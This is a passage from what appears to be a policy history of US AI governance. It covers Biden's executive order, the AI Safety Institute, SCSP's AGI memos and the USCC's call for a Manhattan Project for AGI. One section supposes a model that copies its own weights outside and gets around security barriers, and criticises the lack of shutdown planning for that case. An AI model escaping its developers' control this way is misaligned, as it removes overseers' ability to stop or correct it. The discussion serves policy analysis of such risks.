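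This was a reasonable answer for the models of 2024, and it reassured developers who had feared that the order was the first step toward a ban. Critics of open release pointed out that the policy depends on officials noticing a danger before someone publishes the model. As a precaution, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute, which would have applied to Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the order nor the department's report adopted this idea.

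### The AI Safety Institute

Biden gave NIST much of the job of learning how to test these models. It had to write guidelines for red-team tests and create benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm. The order does not mention an AI Safety Institute, but two days after it was signed, Vice President Kamala Harris announced one in London during a visit for a British summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department placed the institute inside NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the White House. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

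The institute had no power to demand access to a model. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not make the results public and left out other frontier companies. The institute and its British counterpart chose to publish joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both companies could have withdrawn, so if the institute had found a serious danger, it would have had to persuade the developer to delay the release.

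### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden had also ordered a plan for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which Executive Order 14110 mostly did not cover. He signed the plan on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the best performance on public benchmarks or similar tests, and relies less on a count of operations. This standard rises as models improve, which avoids the problem of a fixed threshold, but it also makes it harder for a company to know whether a model in development will qualify.

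Biden made the institute the main contact between the government and AI companies for voluntary testing. He gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The testers had to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. These criteria were more specific than the order's phrase about evading human control.

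Other agencies received the classified work. The National Security Agency had to develop rapid tests of models' ability to aid cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had to examine a frontier model's knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons within 30 days of receiving the model. These assignments make sense, since an ordinary testing company cannot legally know which nuclear facts a model should withhold.

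About half of the memorandum concerns the adoption of AI. Biden told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to hire technical staff faster, simplify buying so small companies could compete, and share computing facilities. He also set up a group of officials to recommend changes to the procurement rules. Agencies had to identify the uses of AI they would prohibit and the "high-impact" uses that needed testing and human oversight. They could waive some of these safeguards when a mission required it. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that this left the agencies to police themselves.

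The commissioners had already asked for much of this, including easier visas for foreign experts, shared computing power for university researchers, faster procurement, full-time officials responsible for AI, and joint work with allies. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, as the commissioners had also wanted. On these subjects, the memorandum was an attempt to finish their program more than three years after their final report.

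The order's new element was testing commercial models for harm they might enable users to cause. In their chapter on reliability, the National Security Commission on AI's commissioners had focused on whether systems would work for the agencies that used them. A model that correctly answered every question, including how to grow anthrax, would have passed most of their tests. Biden also told the intelligence agencies to treat American AI companies as likely targets of spying and to protect their technical secrets. The commissioners had recommended better cybersecurity for research, but they had not expected the most important AI secrets to belong to a few chatbot companies.

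The White House text also says that one general system might replace many separate tools, which gives the government a reason to change how it buys software. The commissioners had not developed this idea. Neither the order nor the memorandum uses the term AGI, and both concern abilities that a model could have well before it matched people at most kinds of mental work.

### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

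Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order. Later writers often say the second order revoked Biden's, as does the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the Congressional Research Service identifies the first.

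The duty to report ended at once, and the Commerce Department never finished its permanent rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the order showed that a government can administer this kind of reporting, but concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. Even the first claim is generous, because the department had time for an initial survey but never ran the quarterly system that would have shown whether reporting worked.

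The October memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months longer than the order. Many of its deadlines passed under Trump, who replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's version outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The emphasis did change, but Biden had also wanted the agencies to adopt AI quickly, and Trump still requires the systems they use to be steerable and controllable.

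The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. The idea of a special category for the strongest models also returned in June 2026, when Trump told officials to define a "covered frontier model" based on a model's cyber abilities. Participation in the review is voluntary for companies.

The 10²⁶ figure lasted longer in state law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later training, which partly closes the gap that Anderljung and colleagues had described. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law's examples of catastrophic risks include all three of the order's dangers in some form: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks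 without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Trump administration opposes such laws, and the White House argued in December 2025 that different rules in fifty states would be especially hard on start-ups.

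The fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations is likely to cause more trouble for the states than it did for Biden, whose order lapsed before any publicly known general-purpose model had crossed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above it by the end of 2028. California's legislators anticipated the problem and told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027.

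## The Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021 to 2026

Like Biden's officials, the commission's leaders tried to finish its work. In October 2021, the month the commission closed, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit research group near Washington. They kept the commission's message about China and technology. AGI was a minor part of their first report, in 2022, but by January 2025 their staff were sending Donald Trump's transition team a plan to reach AGI before China.

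### From a public commission to a private project

Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in the preface to SCSP's first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), that the commission had left "much unfinished business". They thought AI was one of several technologies that would decide the rivalry with China, and they wanted plans for the others too.

Bajraktari was born in Kosovo and saw the American-led NATO intervention there in 1999. In a sponsored interview, *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, he said he joined the Defense Department to repay that service. He later became chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, and then ran the commission's staff. Some of that staff followed him to SCSP.

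Henry Kissinger had the idea of continuing as a private group, according to AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine about SCSP. Kissinger, a former secretary of state, was then in his nineties and writing a book about AI with Schmidt. In the 1950s he had directed the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller created to work out what the United States should do about the Soviet Union. Experts from business, universities and government wrote a series of papers, later collected in the book *Prospect for America*. In a letter at the front of the 2022 report, Kissinger recalled that they had hoped to explain matters the government found hard to explain to the public.

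The magazine credits the Rockefeller study with shaping policy under four presidents. Part of that influence came from its members' later careers, since Kissinger served Nixon and Ford as secretary of state and Rockefeller became Ford's vice president. SCSP's first board was also well connected. It included Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, and Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Congress created the commission. The other members were Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, who had worked on Trump's National Security Council. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave his speech on advanced chips at SCSP's conference four days after the first report came out (Boston Global Forum, 2022).

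Because SCSP is private, it is also exempt from the commission's legal duty to hold open meetings and release records. Outsiders can read its finished reports but have no right to see drafts or learn who argued for what.

### Schmidt's money and investments

The preface to the first report calls SCSP "privately funded" without naming a donor, but Schmidt has been its main backer. Critics had already objected to the investments he made in AI companies while he chaired the commission. In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon how it had checked him for conflicts of interest when he served on its advisory bodies.

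The same objection applies to SCSP. In 2021, Schmidt was one of Anthropic's first outside investors, and he still owned a large stake in Google's parent company. Both companies would be obvious suppliers for the national AGI programs that SCSP later proposed. He also built a drone business, which agreed in July 2025 to make drones for Ukraine. That summer, AI Today presented Ukraine's drone makers as an example for the American military and quoted Schmidt on the need for faster innovation.

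In their published answer, Schmidt and Bajraktari describe SCSP as private but "publicly minded and staunchly nonpartisan". Its board members had worked for both parties, which supports the claim of nonpartisanship. But a group can be fair to both parties and still favor its founder's investments. A better defense is that Schmidt had pressed the Pentagon to modernize its software since 2016, and that some of SCSP's proposals would cost AI companies money. In the memo to Trump's team, for example, the staff asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards and strict export controls. Neither point removes the conflict of interest, which readers should know about when SCSP asks for public spending on AI.

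### A contest over many technologies, 2022

The first report treats AI as part of a "constellation" of emerging technologies that also includes biotechnology and new forms of energy. Schmidt and Bajraktari predicted the next wave of inventions would come in the physical world and biology. The staff had consulted more than 225 experts in panels on subjects ranging from the economy to intelligence.

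The project also described what defeat would look like. In its scenario, China controls the world's digital networks, dominates the supply of clean energy equipment, and uses other countries' dependence to silence them. American power grids and ports contain Chinese components that Beijing can sabotage, and China eventually annexes Taiwan. China achieves all this by selling products that other countries come to rely on, and no one in the scenario builds AGI.

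The main remedy was organizational. SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda* lists six challenges, beginning with a national process for spotting promising breakthroughs and an industrial strategy to turn them into economic strength. AGI is not one of the six. The agenda was close to the commission's program but included more technologies.

In the preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari quoted the phrase "the most important century" from an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for Matheny's center at Georgetown. Karnofsky argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century, and he worried that such AI might have aims of its own. But SCSP's founders used his phrase to describe technology in general.

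### Generative AI, 2023

A year later SCSP's staff had a much higher opinion of AI. In September 2023 they published *Generative AI*, which includes six memos to senior officials on subjects such as defense, intelligence and the economy. A task force of researchers and frontier AI companies advised them. Andrew Moore, a former commissioner, co-chaired it.

The staff called language models a "step change" in what AI could do. They thought the models might be a significant step toward AGI and cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers that described experiments with GPT-4. They wrote that AGI was "increasingly" coming into view. Two and a half years earlier, the commission's draft had put such breakthroughs decades away.

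The project's advice had changed less than its forecast. It asked the government to provide more data and computing power, attract talented people, write sensible rules and use the new tools in its own work. Like the commissioners, the project considered people the most important element of leadership in AI. It proposed that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had formed the month before, prioritize better decisions, better operations, training and new defenses. The project also followed its own advice about adoption by using ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to find research, suggest text and test its arguments, with people checking the results.

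The staff also compared their own time to the years before the First World War, when industrial growth and rivalry between powers had ended in disaster. One of the report's two objectives was therefore to avoid "a destabilizing AI arms race" through talks, shared rules and openness among governments. The other was for the United States and its allies to lead in AI. These objectives can conflict, because a rival may speed up in response to an effort to stay ahead. In the summary, the staff presented American leadership as the way to achieve both.

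### AGI moves to the front, 2024

SCSP published *Vision for Competitiveness* in May 2024. SCSP says it modeled the report on NSC-68, a secret 1950 paper that urged President Harry Truman to begin a huge military buildup against the Soviet Union. The report treats 2025 to 2030 as the decisive years. NewsUSA's *New Report Outlines a Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), a promotional article, lists six technologies that the report predicts will determine national power, with AGI first. AGI was not among the six challenges in 2022.

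The strategy covered much besides AI. It described China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors". It considered whether to continue as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilize the strength of the "free world", and recommended mobilizing. Its writers already wanted this, and AGI gave them another reason for it.

The volume came out less than a week before *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the government to take over its development. People sometimes credit him with bringing these ideas to Washington. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, notes that SCSP's volume came first and suggests that fairly mainstream security experts were already moving the same way. The dates support this,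 but they do not show that many officials outside SCSP agreed.

Bajraktari then made the case to a wider audience in *The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming*, published in Foreign Policy on 30 September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. He compared tools like ChatGPT to the Wright brothers' first airplane and AGI to the B-2 stealth bomber, according to AI Today. The comparison shows how large a change he expected, but it is a poor guide to timing, because the two aircraft first flew 86 years apart and he was writing about a single presidency.

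He was more careful in the sponsored interview, where he said he expected the next president to see "the first sparks of the impact" of AGI. That prediction is hard to disprove, since almost any striking advance could count as a spark. He also wanted the White House to lead a national effort to prepare for AGI, which can still make sense if AGI may come later, because new laws, power plants and data centers take years.

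### The memo to Trump's transition team

In January 2025 the staff turned this general advice into proposals for the new president. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* is one of a series of memos on different subjects. PJ Maykish, an SCSP adviser who had also worked for the commission, presented the memo on AGI in the SCSP podcast *AGI with PJ Maykish*.

The memo compares the United States with China. American firms had the best models and in 2023 attracted almost nine times as much private investment in AI as Chinese firms. China had two institutes that openly pursued AGI and about twice America's electricity supply (8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439 in 2022). The staff concluded that the United States was ahead in technology but that China was better organized. They noted that the United States had no national program with AGI in its name.

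The staff wanted several large national programs, or "moonshots," at once, each pursuing AGI in a different way. Their model was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Two months earlier, the U.S.-China commission had urged Congress to fund a program like it. Running several programs is reasonable if nobody knows which method will work, because several attempts have a better chance of success than one.

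Running more than one AGI program would be expensive. The best models of the time needed tens of thousands of costly chips, and in the same month as the memo, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. The project's staff argued that the country could afford more than one program because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". Their memo has no cost estimates, whereas the National Security Commission on AI had published a table of sums for Congress. The memo suggests only that the government create new funding vehicles for the programs and a bank to lend to and invest in large infrastructure projects.

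One program would put a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington region. A general would run it, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. The staff had Operation Warp Speed in mind, the 2020 program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. They expected military land and engineers to shorten the wait for permits, and officials would have AGI applications nearby.

It is unclear whether this cluster would train new models or run models that companies had already built. The staff wrote of "acquiring" AGI platforms, which suggests buying, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests building. To train a leading model, the government would need researchers who mostly worked for private companies, while to run one it would mainly need chips, electricity and a contract. Biden pursued a simpler version of the idea on 14 January 2025, when he told the Pentagon and the Energy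 Department to find federal land where companies could build and own large AI data centers.

For quick results, the staff proposed a six-month steering committee that would report directly to the president and start the moonshots. Its model was the National Defense Research Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered World War II. The 1940 committee gave contracts to universities and companies instead of building government laboratories for everything, and its work included radar and early research toward the atomic bomb.

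The comparison leaves out some of what helped the earlier committee succeed. Its members had money to spend, and its work continued for years inside a larger agency. SCSP's version would have half a year, and the scientists it most needed might work for companies competing for its contracts. For the longer term, the staff also wanted a small team of strategists under the vice president. The commissioners had wanted something similar, a White House Technology Competitiveness Council chaired by the vice president.

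### Attack options and counter-proliferation

The memo's most aggressive proposal was for the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turned against the United States. Examples included systems that would design biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or spread propaganda among Americans. The staff thought the government had organized too late for cyber warfare and did not want to repeat the mistake.

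If a rival's AI were breaking into American power companies from a known data center, the president might respond by corrupting the system with a cyberattack, cutting the building's power, or bombing it. But copies of the model may be running elsewhere, so destroying one building may not stop the attacks, and the rival may see a strike on its territory as the start of a war. The government also has to be sure who is responsible. The memo does not discuss these difficulties, although a first memo to a president could reasonably leave them to military planners.

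The word "delay" makes most sense for a system that is still in development. If the president could attack unfinished systems because they might become weapons, Beijing could claim the same right to attack American ones.

Schmidt, SCSP's chairman, wrote about this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. The paper argued that a country close to controlling the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, beginning with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centers. It argued that this threat could keep every country from trying, and warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI, the model SCSP's staff had recommended two months earlier, would provoke such attacks.

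For defense, the memo proposes counter-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous weapons from spreading. American agencies already track people who try to obtain materials for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and the staff wanted the same agencies to cover AGI. The staff asked for export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data; better protection against theft at companies and universities; and clear rules on model weights.

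Export controls work best on things that are rare and hard to copy, so the commissioners had preferred to control chipmaking machines rather than algorithms. Unpublished source code is easier to protect than a published algorithm, but a thief can still carry it out on a small drive. Because export law alone will not stop that, the memo's cybersecurity proposals are more promising than its controls on code.

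The staff left two of the hardest questions open. They wrote that the country needed "a simple position" on models with published weights and should clarify whether government or business ought to be in charge of AGI.

### The forecast for 2025

The memo's urgency rests partly on a claim that "the next level of AGI" would probably arrive that year. The staff gave two main sources. One was a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that divides progress toward AGI into levels:

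| Level | How the system performs on a wide range of mental tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as well as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" put ChatGPT at the first level of its scale, so by that scale some AGI already existed. The next level would match a typical skilled adult at most mental work. An official who did not follow the footnote could easily have read the claim as a forecast that AGI would first arrive in 2025.

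The other source was *Reflections*, a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman. He wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI and that AI agents might begin to join the workforce in 2025. The staff's claim went further than his prediction, because an agent can be useful in a few jobs without matching skilled adults at most of them. Altman also had an interest in making AGI seem close, because he was raising money to build it. He knew more than most people about unreleased models, but a proposal for several Manhattan Projects needed evidence from someone with less to gain.

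It is hard to say whether the forecast came true, because Morris and colleagues offered principles for testing their levels but no finished test. Coding agents became much more useful during 2025, which fits Altman's prediction better than SCSP's version of it.

### How much of the commission's agenda survived

The memo still treats China as the opponent and still recommends better organization and more public money. The staff cited page 43 of the commission's final report to support their list of hostile AGI systems. The commissioners had worried about people using AI for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, none of which requires AGI. The memo presents much the same threats as reasons for an AGI strategy.

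The clearest change is in the government's first priority. The commissioners mainly wanted agencies to learn to use existing AI, whereas in 2025 SCSP's staff wanted the president to secure systems that had not yet been built, through computing clusters, energy and secrecy. The memo mentions talent, which the commissioners had ranked first, only in a clause and a footnote, and none of its recommendations concerns visas or training. SCSP may have meant to cover talent elsewhere in the series of memos. But the omission weakens the plan, because a program to build AGI would depend on a small number of exceptional researchers, many of them born abroad.

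The aim of avoiding an arms race also faded. The memo still recommends international cooperation on security and shared standards, but its stated goal is American "domination".

Trump's administration did not follow the plan closely. The memo calls for strict export controls and protection for model weights. Trump instead allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China, and in May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce Biden's diffusion rule, which contained the only American export control on weights.

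### Losing control of an American system

All the threats the memo names come from rivals, thieves or saboteurs. None of its recommendations concerns a system that escapes its developers' control. The words "safe and controllable" appear, but they describe the goals of a Chinese institute. The proposal for international standards to "mitigate global risks" could be read broadly enough to cover loss of control, although the staff did not mention that problem.

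Suppose the cluster near Washington trained a model that learned to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The security standards in the memo might help, because a barrier that stops a spy from sending the weights out may also stop the model. But engineers who expect a spy will watch employees and intruders, and may give the model access to the tools it needs to get around the barrier. The president would have no plan for shutting down the model, because the plan for attacking a hostile system covers only foreign ones.

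By January 2025 the subject was familiar in Washington. The memo doesn't mention Biden's executive order, which had named evasion of human control as a danger more than a year earlier, or the tests of a leading OpenAI model that the government's AI Safety Institute had just published.

In its other work, SCSP says more about risk in general. The 2023 report warns of disinformation and threats to privacy, and proposes international bodies to reduce "high-consequence risks". Its summary also cautions against being "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk". In the sponsored interview, Bajraktari named lost jobs and false information as the main dangers. Maykish came closest to the problem of control in 2025, when he told AI Today that countries needed agreements to avoid a race for "weaponized AI that no one can control". He was talking about weapons and what governments choose to build,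 so such agreements would not help a laboratory that had lost control of its own model.

A likely reason for this gap is SCSP's focus on competition, which its founders called the group's "organizing principle" in 2022. People who study a rivalry look first for what the other side might do. But a model that does not follow its developers' instructions is a danger to whichever country builds it, and an early American lead could mean that the United States faces that danger first.

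### From AGI back to adoption, 2025

After the memo, SCSP put much of its effort into teaching and persuasion. In March 2025 it and Coursera launched an online AI course for middle managers at national security agencies, which it hoped about 25,000 federal workers would finish. Its staff visited universities to recruit students for what they called a national project, and in June SCSP held a large AI exhibition in Washington. Like the commission's work, these efforts were meant to help agencies use AI and find people who understood it.

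Energy became more prominent in SCSP's work. Abigail Kukura, its director for future technology platforms, called energy "the first bottleneck" for AI, because a single data center could need as much electricity as a city and a new transmission line could take ten years to build. SCSP also set up a commission on fusion power, although no one had yet built a working fusion power plant.

The staff kept promoting the AGI programs in milder language. AI Today repeated the memo's argument for pursuing several efforts at once but replaced "moonshot" with phrases such as "ambitious national effort". It also compared the plan to the Apollo moon landings. The magazine called AGI "imminent" but said it would come through a series of advances, including larger models, new designs and teams of specialized agents. A government that expects gradual progress has less reason to rely on one crash program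 and more reason to keep measuring what each new model can do.

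## The 2024 recommendation to Congress of a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official body, published its annual report to Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations, by MeriTalk's count, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. SCSP proposed much the same thing to Trump's team two months later in its "moonshot" memo. The USCC report contains almost nothing else about AGI, in China or elsewhere.

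### How the U.S.-China commission works

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, the month President Bill Clinton signed a law giving China permanent normal trade relations. USCC says the law requires it to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security, and to recommend laws where appropriate. The Republican and Democratic leaders of each chamber choose three of its twelve members each.

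Two members of the commission, Michael Kuiken and Leland Miller, explained its work in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Kuiken had spent two decades on congressional staffs, partly as national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, who then appointed him. Miller, who runs a company that collects data on the Chinese economy, was appointed by House Speaker Mike Johnson. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each jointly chaired by one member from each party. Its final report is about 800 pages long and covers subjects from Taiwan to batteries. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) drew on 50 witnesses.

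The members based the 2024 technology chapter on a hearing on 1 February 2024, conversations with experts and public sources. Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel led the hearing. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he had a professional interest in government spending on AI. He became under secretary of state for economic affairs in 2025.

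### The definition and the two measures

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) recommended that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The version MeriTalk quoted has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The two halves of this definition set different standards, so the program's managers would not know when they had finished. A system that worked as well as an ordinary lawyer, chemist and programmer might meet the first standard but would fail the second.

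The recommendation includes two measures for Congress. One is broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and agencies cannot promise money it has not yet provided. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, usually up to five, and compensate the supplier if the agency cancels. The Navy buys submarines this way, which allows shipyards to order steel in bulk and hire workers. Data center companies also spend most of their money before they earn any, so a five-year federal commitment would help them borrow. But chips become outdated much faster than submarines, so the government could still be paying for old chips in the fourth year. The members named no sum, and Reuters noted, in a report carried by ThePrint, that they gave no specific investment strategies.

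The other measure is a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to demand reports from AI developers. Under this system, companies must fill orders rated DO before ordinary ones, and orders rated DX before all others. A factory that makes large electrical transformers might have an ordinary order from a hospital, a DO order from an air base and a DX order from an AI data center. If it could not fill them all on time, it would have to supply the data center first, even if the hospital had ordered a year earlier.

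The Pentagon gives the DX rating to very few programs. In 2007 it gave one to the mine-resistant trucks that troops urgently needed in Iraq. DX orders have equal priority with one another, so the rating helps less as more orders carry it. An "AI ecosystem" could include chips, cables, turbines, cooling equipment and software, and thousands of DX orders for them would compete with each other and with the nuclear weapons programs that already have the rating. The rating would also have limited force over the supply of chips, where the shortage was worst. Nvidia would have to serve the project before its other customers, but an American rating does not bind the factories in Taiwan that make its chips.

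Neither measure concerns safety. The members did not ask who would test or control the system, or what to do if nobody could control it.

### What the report shows about China

The chapter's section on AI is about 26 pages long and never mentions AGI. The witnesses it cites testified about other subjects. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, by Ngor Luong of CSET, surveys Chinese investment, institutions and regulation. The chapter also cites two RAND researchers, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga on propaganda and Edward Parker on quantum technology.

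On AI in general the members had plenty of evidence, and most of it showed the United States ahead.

| Part of AI | Who was ahead | Evidence in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States and partners | Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the best logic chips |
| Cloud computing | United States | Three American companies had 67 percent of the world market; China's top three had about 8 percent |
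| Models | United States | Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind |
| Data | Mixed | China had more data on behavior and public spaces; American data were better and more diverse |
| Researchers | United States, by a shrinking margin | 57 percent of the top 2 percent worked there in 2022, and 12 percent in China |

The closest thing in the chapter to a Chinese national project is Eastern Data Western Computing, a plan to build data centers in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion, and companies and other investors more than $28.4 billion. The centers could help train an advanced model, but Beijing was building them for the whole digital economy. The members also mentioned Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. That project proves that China can run a crash program, but not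 whether it had one for AGI.

Other facts in the chapter are evidence against a crash program. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of Baidu complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. Regulators required companies to test their models with at least 20,000 questions, many of them political. CSET had studied almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020. Of these, 119 concerned AI, most often for autonomous vehicles and surveillance.

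The members could have found better evidence. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo had called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company was aiming for AGI. These statements show that AGI had supporters in China, but they don't show that the state had a program to build it first.

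### Aschenbrenner's essays

Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* had proposed something close to a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024.

Aschenbrenner made his forecast by extending past trends. He estimated that the compute used for the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms added as much again, for a combined tenfold gain in "effective compute" each year. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, and four years later GPT-4 could pass university exams. He thought another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce models able to do the work of AI researchers. Many copies of such a model could then speed up AI research and soon lead to superintelligence.

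Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it infers a model's ability from effective compute. The scaling research of 2020 did not show how far a model's prediction error must fall before the model can replace a researcher. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, since he had started an investment firm focused on AGI.

He expected the government to take over by 2027 or 2028, and wanted the laboratories to protect their secrets from China immediately. He also wrote a long section on the difficulty of controlling systems smarter than people, and argued that an American lead would provide time to solve it.

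Public evidence that the USCC got its recommendation from Aschenbrenner is slight, though he may have made the idea easier to propose. His essays did reach people near power, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended them online that September. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, wrote that "many important people" had read them. That is one person's impression, and the same commenter added that the background work predated Aschenbrenner's involvement. The USCC held its hearing four months before the essays appeared. Its two measures, on contracts and supplies, were not the steps Aschenbrenner considered most urgent, and its members left out his concern about control.

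### Was there a race?

On the day of publication, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that little in the report caught his attention except this recommendation. He said it lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once.

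The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for proof of Helberg's claim and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentioned AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending the program. China's 2017 national plan aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely pointed out was close to what market analysts were forecasting anyway. He also found technical mistakes. The members wrote about "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that few people with technical knowledge had checked the text, though they do not refute the recommendation.

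Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely reprinted a reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, which summarizes what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project." By this account, Chinese leaders were more worried about chips, Taiwan and the aging population, and expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years. Hsu's conversations were a small sample, and a secret program would not have come up in them. Gwern's main question, which does not depend on Hsu's account, is what the United States would do with its lead if it reached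 AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten war or just enjoy the economic growth, while China would have strong reason to start a crash program of its own. RAND's researchers and Schmidt soon made related arguments about provoking a rival.

The history of the bomb strengthens this objection. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, and by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

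The comparison also fails on practical grounds. The government had to pay for everything in 1942 because no company had a reason to build an atomic bomb, whereas by 2024 several companies were already spending billions of dollars of their own to build AGI. The bomb's designers also knew what they were making and could test whether it worked, but the USCC's definition of AGI provides no way to test whether someone has built it.

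In February 2025 Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, again made the case for the proposal to Axios, in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Their best argument is probably that power plants and data centers take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a Chinese program may be too late to respond. That is a good reason to build power plants and improve intelligence on Chinese laboratories, but a weaker reason to announce a race, because an announcement gives China proof of an American program. By November 2026 Beijing was proposing to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to USCC, so it had come to see them as strategic goods. American chip controls, DeepSeek's success and the models' growing abilities could each explain that change even if the recommendation had no effect.

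### What Congress did, and the Genesis Mission

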